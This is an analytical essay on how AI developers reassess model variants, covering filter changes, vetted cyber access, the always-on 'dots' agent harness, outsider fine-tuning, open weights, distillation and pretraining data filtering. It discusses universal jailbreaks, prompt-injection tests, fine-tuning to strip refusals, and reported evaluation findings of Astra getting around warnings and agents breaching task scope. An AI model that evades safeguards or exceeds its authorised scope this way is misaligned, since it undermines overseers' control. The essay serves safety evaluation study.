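Frequent releases leave less time for testing, though they don't necessarily mean light testing. OpenAI (2026) added two appendices to Astra's system card in September, one for Sol and Luna and one for an agent product called dots. Together with the original card, the October update, and the assessments of Terra, Rosalind and GPT-6.2, that makes seven assessments in the eleven weeks to 17 November, or about one every 13 days. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but outside testing is slower. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra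 on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release.

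## Does the same model need reassessment when its safeguards or tools change?

A developer can also create a new variant without further training, for example by loosening the filters for some customers or putting the model in a harness that lets it work for days without supervision. The developer then has to establish separately whether the capability result still holds and whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

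If only the filters change, the capability result still holds, provided the developer measured it without filters. The safeguards need a new justification, because some users can now get answers that the old filters blocked. A new harness can affect both the capability result and the safeguards, since it may let the model do more and may make protections designed for a chat window less effective. OpenAI's framework covers a deployment change that makes either the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report out of date.

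### Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic releases one model under two names. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is the version for approved organisations. Anthropic began doing this with version 5 in June 2026 and continued with 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. It describes the 5.1 pair as "two configurations" of one model and covers both in a single system card.

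The two versions can share a capability result if it comes from the less restricted one, as it did in Anthropic's biology assessment of the June pair. Filters can only reduce the help a model gives, so Fable can't help an attacker more than Mythos can. But if Anthropic underestimates the model, it may choose inadequate protection for both products.

Anthropic's automated alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be similar because it has the same underlying model. That inference is sound for tendencies such as deception, which external filters don't change. But the assessment also counted cooperation with users' misuse, and Fable 5 should do better than Mythos 5 on that measure because its filters catch some of the requests.

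Fable 5's safeguards need their own assessment. Its filters look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic presumably included distillation because a student model trained on Fable's answers could pick up some of its skills without its filters. Requests that the filters catch go to a weaker model that Anthropic has already assessed, but any they miss give the user everything Mythos 5 can do, apart from what the model itself refuses. The case for releasing Fable to everyone therefore depends on how often the filters miss risky requests.

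Suppose the filters miss 10% of risky requests, and an attacker needs answers to five separate questions. If the misses are independent and the attacker asks each question once, the chance of getting all five answers is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But if one trick gets past the filters on either all five questions or none, the chance is 1 in 10. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its biology safeguards. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. It also searches for "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that work on many requests, because they would defeat this argument.

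Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5, so the justification for releasing it depends heavily on who gets access. Axios reports that Anthropic planned to offer the model, in collaboration with the US government, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity versions

OpenAI offers vetted defenders both kinds of variant: existing models with looser filters, and models it has trained further.

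| Version | Weights | What changes | Capability rating in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Same as GPT-5.5 | Filters refuse less | No separate rating |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Trained further | Model refuses less; later also more capable | None given at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Same as GPT-5.6 Sol | System-level filters removed | Sol's: High, below Critical |
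| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Fine-tuned from GPT-5.6 Sol | Model refuses less and is better at some tasks | Its own: High, below Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Built on Astra | Trained to find flaws and stay within an authorised scope | Has its own system card |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack using the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built the live attack and checked it on a test system.

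OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in May 2026, mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. That was a reason to expect GPT-5.5's capability result to hold for the new model, though training can have unintended effects. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June, less than seven weeks after the release, OpenAI updated the model to be "more permissive and more capable". The name stayed the same, so customers and outside evaluators could not tell from it that this reason no longer applied.

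In August OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual system-level filters, though Sol still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red gives them specially trained models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completes advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing Sol's filters made little difference for these requests because its trained refusals provided almost all the protection.

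The filters greatly reduce completion rates on less extreme work. OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raises the completion rate for writing an exploit that confirms a flaw from 5% to 90% for Sol and from 2.4% to 92% for Astra. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the rate rises from 8% to 66% for Sol and from 7.4% to 76.9% for Astra. The weights are identical in each comparison. A capability assessment meant to measure what the model can do without refusals should already reflect the higher rates, so OpenAI doesn't need a new capability test for Daybreak Blue, but it does need a new argument that the people who get access won't misuse it.

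### A fine-tuned version needs its own tests

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a different case because OpenAI trained it to find unknown flaws and develop exploits. Its parent was already rated High, so the presumption in footnote 6 did not apply, and OpenAI assessed the new model before launch. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach Critical.

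The new model beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity, but did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the weaker result to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol did best with the standard 300 turns per model, but its lead narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A developer that ran only ExploitBench, at the standard setting, could have concluded that the specialised model was less dangerous than its parent.

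At launch, OpenAI published little evidence for the rating, giving only a one-paragraph conclusion and promising a system card later. In the same announcement, it said it had used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which an attacker could combine to escape one of the engine's internal barriers. The model also found three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. These findings don't contradict the rating. One route to Critical requires working exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention, and OpenAI did not say how much its researchers guided the work. Without that information, readers can't judge how far below Critical the model was.

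Further training can also weaken a safeguard that the developer leaves in place. One of OpenAI's filters checks the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the filter separately for each one. A filter tuned on Sol might work less well on a fine-tuned version of Sol. This can't happen when a developer only changes who has access.

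GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November 2026. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it is based on Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws. Astra was already rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, so the specialised model could be much more capable without getting a higher rating. Separate tests are still useful because they show whether the safeguards chosen for Astra are strong enough for a more capable model. They can also check whether the model keeps to the limits that researchers set, which was one of OpenAI's aims in training it. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI at first limited access to a small number of approved customers.

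OpenAI handled its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, in much the same way, and lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

### How vetting replaces refusals

Refusals are based on what a user asks, so they can't distinguish a defender who needs to confirm a flaw from an attacker who wants to exploit it when both type the same words. Vetting suits cybersecurity because it is based on who the user is.

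Vetting users can replace refusals and filters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a public service has 10 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. If refusals and filters stop 99% of these attackers, one gets dangerous help. A programme for defenders has 10,000 applicants, but attackers are more common among them, at 1 in 1,000, or ten people, because the programme offers what they want. If vetting rejects 90% of these attackers, one gets in, and the model refuses few of that person's requests. One attacker gets help in both cases. In the programme, the number rises to three if vetting rejects only 70%, or if criminals take over two approved accounts.

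Much of OpenAI's programme addresses these two weak points. OpenAI verifies identities, restricts approved uses, requires legal attestations and monitors accounts. Since 1 September, it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. It also restricts access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk places, and lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

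OpenAI's accounts differ on how much filtering remains for approved users. In August it wrote that Daybreak Blue "removes" the system-level guardrails. A month later, in Astra's system card, it wrote that its access programmes keep monitoring users and still block the most dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI may have tightened the programme, or the August wording may have been imprecise. The difference matters because continued monitoring could catch an attacker who had passed the vetting.

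Vetting also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. A trustworthy security researcher could ask GPT-5.6-Cyber to test one server, and the model could attack another. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It encourages customers to isolate the model from live systems and the open internet, and to turn on a reviewer that can block dangerous actions. Some of the protection therefore depends on customers following this advice.

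### Dots: a new harness for Astra

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It can use connected accounts, follow up by email or text message, and delegate work to subagents. A time budget guides how long it works.

In the appendix on dots, OpenAI carries over Astra's ratings of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity and reports no new capability tests in either area. It prepared a separate Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group used in recommending the launch. OpenAI therefore treated the safeguards, but not the capability ratings, as needing a new assessment.

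Most of the new tests concern the risks of a dot working unsupervised. A dot reads many emails from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack an AI agent. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, an automated attacker refined its emails after each failure, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded either.

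When a test records no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Counting each email as a trial gives 3/16,600, or about 0.02% per email. But emails in the same run reach the same agent and may succeed or fail together. Counting each run as a trial gives 3/100, so up to about 3% of such runs could still contain a successful attack. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies in response, but launched dots while still working on some known vulnerabilities. It argued that attacks exploiting them typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

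The results on long sequences of work are less reassuring. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, several related tasks and a final task, and often changed what the dot was allowed to do without saying so. Reviewers flagged moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. They found no severe breaches.

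Some increase is unavoidable, because each extra task is another chance to make a mistake. If a dot had the same chance p of a breach on each of the seven tasks in the shorter runs, then

1 − (1 − p)^7 = 0.086, so p ≈ 1.3%.

At that rate, 14% of the twelve-task runs would contain a breach, but OpenAI observed 19.7%. OpenAI does not give the number of runs alongside these figures, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that the risk per task grows as a dot accumulates information from earlier tasks. Even at a constant 1.3% per task, 72% of 100-task runs would contain at least one breach. Everyday work would probably be easier than these tests, but a dot may also do far more than 100 tasks.

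A larger time budget by itself seems to have little effect on how often Astra tries to get around a warning. At its maximum reasoning setting, it did so in 17.4% of runs. With simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year, it did so in 15.0% to 17.2%. OpenAI notes that Astra used less simulated time when given a year, so the lowest figure may reflect less effort rather than greater compliance.

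OpenAI also compared the rates of severe misbehaviour in dots and in Codex, its coding harness. The rates were similar, and slightly lower for dots at 0.84%. However, dots had a stricter setup, with a custom policy on when to ask for confirmation that was given higher priority. The comparison is fair for the two products, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the harness.

OpenAI tested the misuse filters more directly, by running the same requests through both harnesses. The system blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in each. It blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber requests in dots and 85% in the baseline setup. This is good evidence that the filters work about as well in dots as in the baseline, and the check is simple enough to repeat for any new harness.

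Such checks are necessary because a model's safeguards can depend on the interface. For example, OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in an older developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In a newer interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI monitors those requests but can't link them into a full record or pause the conversation automatically.

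### Could a persistent harness raise dangerous capability?

OpenAI argues that the capability ratings carry over because dots use existing abilities, and neither persistence nor teams of agents are new. This is convincing for cybersecurity. The long runs behind Astra's Critical rating already used web access and teams of subagents, so the original assessment covered a setup much like a dot. Astra is also at the highest threshold, so a better harness could not change its rating, though it could still increase the risk and require stronger safeguards.

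In biology, a dot could in principle move Astra from High to Critical. The tests for Critical involve predicting laboratory results, and more time and more subagents might improve those predictions somewhat. But the list from OpenAI's consultation with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders about the obstacles to creating a new pathogen also included help with operations and laboratory automation. An agent that can email suppliers, keep records and follow up for weeks seems most likely to help with this kind of work. Astra was well short of the indicative scores for Critical, which makes a jump across the threshold unlikely, but the prediction tests don't measure operational help.

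By contrast, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, an earlier agent product released in July 2025, its own High rating in biology. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written in the o3 and o4-mini system card that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so an agent product could plausibly be the first to cross the threshold. Dots use a model that was already rated High, so OpenAI would have learned nothing from testing for High again. The two decisions are consistent if an agent product needs new capability tests only for thresholds that its underlying model hasn't reached.

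By that standard, the biggest gap in the dots assessment is AI self-improvement. Astra is below High in this area, so it still has a threshold to cross, but the capability assessment in the dots appendix covers only biology and cybersecurity. Persistence could well matter here, because research involves running experiments, waiting for the results and trying again. Some of Astra's self-improvement tests limit how long the model can work. PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model, half the time allowed in the full version, while a dot could continue for days. OpenAI could check whether the extra time matters by running the same test in the dots harness with a longer limit and comparing the scores.

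## What changes when outsiders can fine-tune the model?

A dot gives Astra more tools and more time, but OpenAI still controls the weights. Outsiders who fine-tune a model change its weights and can produce variants that the developer has never tested.

Some outsiders will want to remove the model's refusals, and others will want to add skill in a particular field, which can be dangerous even if they mean no harm. A capability test on a helpful-only version accounts for the loss of refusals but not for added skill. To cover added skill, the developer has to consider everything outsiders could turn the model into.

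Let D(m) be the dangerous ability of a model m. An outsider with a budget B can turn the original model, M, into any one of a large family of descendants, and the developer needs to know the most dangerous of them:

D*(B) = the highest D(m) among all descendants of M that cost no more than B.

Testing only the original model measures its capability before outsiders fine-tune it. If the most capable descendant that can be made within a given budget is below a capability threshold, so is every other descendant made within that budget, including those the developer will never see. But nobody can measure that maximum directly. Testers can only train a few descendants, and the strongest of these gives a lower bound. The cost of fine-tuning also falls over time. If it halved every year, a modification that cost $4 million at release would cost $500,000 three years later, so a result that was correct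 at release could become out of date even though the original model's weights had not changed.

### Fine-tuning through a company's service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads example answers, or tasks with a way to score them. The company then trains a private copy of the model, or a small set of extra weights, which the customer uses over the internet. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered fine-tuning of its small reasoning model o4-mini, and Anthropic offered it for Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, through Amazon's cloud service.

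This arrangement leaves the company a lot of control. It can limit which models customers may tune and how much training they may buy, screen the data they upload, and test the tuned model before they can use it. Afterwards it can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, and close the customer's account.

Screening the data is probably the weakest of these measures, because attackers can disguise what they upload and harmless data can also weaken a model's protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that one leading technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working. An honest customer could therefore cause this damage without knowing it, and a reviewer would find nothing suspicious in the data.

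If 2,000 customers each fine-tune one model a month, the developer has 24,000 new variants a year and can't fully assess them all. It can instead assess the service by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, within the service's limits, and checking that the filters still work on the result. Filters that read requests and answers should work more reliably here than filters that read a model's internal activity, because OpenAI has to tune the latter separately for each model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions that OpenAI had run benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, but doesn't give the results or the reason for the test.

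### Open weights

Publishing the weights permanently removes nearly all of this control. For models with dangerous capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The safeguards that OpenAI's framework lists against malicious users (refusals, monitoring and vetted access) don't work for a model that anyone can download, retrain and run privately. An open-weight model rated High would therefore have great difficulty meeting OpenAI's requirements. The decision to publish depends mainly on whether the model, and the versions others are likely to make from it, are below High.

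The one exception is that OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. One company's open release could therefore weaken the standard that another company applies to its closed models.

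### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They noted that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are poor evidence of how much harm a model could do after someone trains it to stop refusing.

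"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Even a $1 million attack would therefore cost about a quarter as much as the original training run. This is a demanding standard compared with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which allowed for post-training that cost only 1% as much as the original training.

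OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It saw a "plausible chance" that fine-tuning could take the model to High in these two areas, so it applied its framework's trigger to versions an attacker might make as well as to the one it planned to release. It left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

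The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because refusals had hidden what the model could do. On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it was roughly level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

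In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The specialised version improved slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, within the margin of error, and scored 3 points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. Without hints, no model broke into any of the simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

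The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which supports the conclusion that it added little beyond them. However, a series of developers could each truthfully report that their model was only slightly more capable than the last open one, until one reached High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Small updates can add up in the same way, but here the increases are spread across companies, and no single developer is responsible for the total.

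The team tested only a few fine-tuned versions, but OpenAI could use the results to judge the many versions outsiders might make, including those based on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. That inference is reasonable if the team came close to the strongest version an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might not have. They had little training data from experts and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they used fairly simple harnesses. They also didn't restore the biology text that OpenAI had removed before pretraining.

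### What the reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test based on unpublished protocols.

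OpenAI rejected three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted all the tests to use stronger harnesses, in which the model would make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. The reviewers also suggested measuring what an attacker could achieve by combining a closed model with an open one that answered whatever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the result would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

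The other disagreement was about the test on errors in published lab protocols. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop using it in threshold decisions because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a unique signal. Weakness at finding protocol errors was one of OpenAI's main reasons for rating the model below High. But the model also fell short of the indicative scores for tacit knowledge and for errors in unpublished protocols, so dropping the disputed test would probably not have changed the rating.

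### Open models in 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on cybersecurity, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI ran such tests itself. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

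GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that required developing an exploit. Removing its refusals would have made no difference on those tasks, although specialised training still might. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The biology results therefore provide some evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but very little about how much it could help someone build a weapon.

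CAISI didn't test any model whose trained refusals had been removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Its assessment is useful for comparing models as released, whereas OpenAI tried to find the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that fine-tuning could produce.

Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Testing is much more useful before the weights are published, because the developer can still change its plans, but Moonshot had little time to act on these results, at most four days before the planned release.

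Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once it has a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment reports no tests of a fine-tuned version.

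AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The length of that gap depends on how it is measured. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's set of 70 narrower hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in overall ability. If those gaps also held for the most difficult attacks, an open model as capable as Astra would appear between January and May 2027. Kimi K3's failure at the final stage of exploitation suggests that it could take longer.

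Government policy on open models is still unsettled. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks reportedly did not cover open models in August, according to *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (The Next Web). The same article reports a good argument for openness: Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

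### Does filtering the training data help?

A developer that can't withdraw a model can try to make dangerous variants harder to produce. According to O'Brien and colleagues, adding protections after pretraining does little, because attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The researchers tried to stop the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

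The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Before training, an automated filter searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted topics and did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

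O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge in the filtered models, although it did so in the others.

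These are strong results compared with earlier research, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker who used 1% of the original computation could train on 18 times as much text, and the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could use far more. Such an attacker might have trouble finding enough relevant text. The experiment shows that filtering makes restoring knowledge more expensive, but not that it would stop a well-funded group.

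Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped. But no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for and combine many sources by itself.

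Later work supports the basic idea. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed about 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge after token filtering as after a leading method that tries to erase it once training is done. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much. With every method, however, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to regain the knowledge. Filtering weakened more slowly than erasure, but results from small models may overstate how well it would protect a large one.

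*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to data filtering in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the network during training and then deletes that part. The model regained the knowledge slowly, even under targeted fine-tuning. This approach can work better than filtering when the labels that mark dangerous text are unreliable, according to *DETER* (2026), which tests another way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* also measures how much fine-tuning a protected model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. This is more useful to a developer than knowing that a model withstood one particular attack, because the developer can compare that amount with how much fine-tuning a likely attacker could do.

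Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about the same in biology. This is probably because half of the data is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. OpenAI's tests also reward reasoning about experiments, which a model can learn from other material.

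AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined models trained on protein data. Filtering lowered the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but fine-tuning could undo the protection. These models are cheap to retrain because they are small, so even a large percentage increase in an attacker's cost may amount to little money. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. On this evidence, a developer that does so should fine-tune its own filtered model and report how much it cost to restore the ability.

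Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A language model can be useful without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but finding software flaws draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for.

### Models that outsiders distil

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights or a fine-tuning service, by training a student model on its answers (distillation). If they publish the student's weights, anyone can download a model with those abilities.

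In November, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply to Axios. Such claims are hard to prove from a model's behaviour alone, because two models can also resemble each other if both were trained on public text containing AI-written answers.

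The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as one possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest hacking tasks. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, might copy that model's typical answers without acquiring the persistence needed for long attacks. If so, ordinary benchmarks would overstate how close the two models are in ability. Less computing power could also explain the gap.

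Developers can't prevent harmful abilities from being transferred to another model just by blocking dangerous answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that an open model can gain harmful scientific ability by training on a frontier model's harmless-looking answers. This is a reason to use filters that target distillation itself, like those on Fable 5.

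When an outsider distils a model, the student gains ability from its teacher, but the teacher's risk assessment doesn't carry over to it. OpenAI's footnote 6 applies only to models that OpenAI distils, and the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists until its release. The student's developer can't safely rely on the teacher's results either, because the student may not have learned the teacher's refusals. If it had several teachers and further training, it could also be more capable than any of them in some areas. Someone therefore has to test the student directly. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, but its assessment is dated 22 days after the weights became available.

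## What happens when a derived model crosses a threshold?

OpenAI can test its own cheaper models before releasing them, and in November 2026 it found that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, had reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. Sol costs a quarter as much to use as GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach that threshold. OpenAI had rated Sol's September predecessor only High. Most of what OpenAI has said about safeguards for Critical models dates from the month before Astra's release.

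### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

After several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that Astra, then still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

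A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

The evidence didn't fit this wording exactly. In the expert-supervised runs, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, and two targets are not obviously "many". In Irregular's separate tests, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one test suite. OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because waiting for Astra to break into a dozen hardened systems would have delayed the safeguards.

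Later evidence supports the decision. The UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design was reviewed for security and which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three models on it with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every run.

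### Did OpenAI have to halt development?

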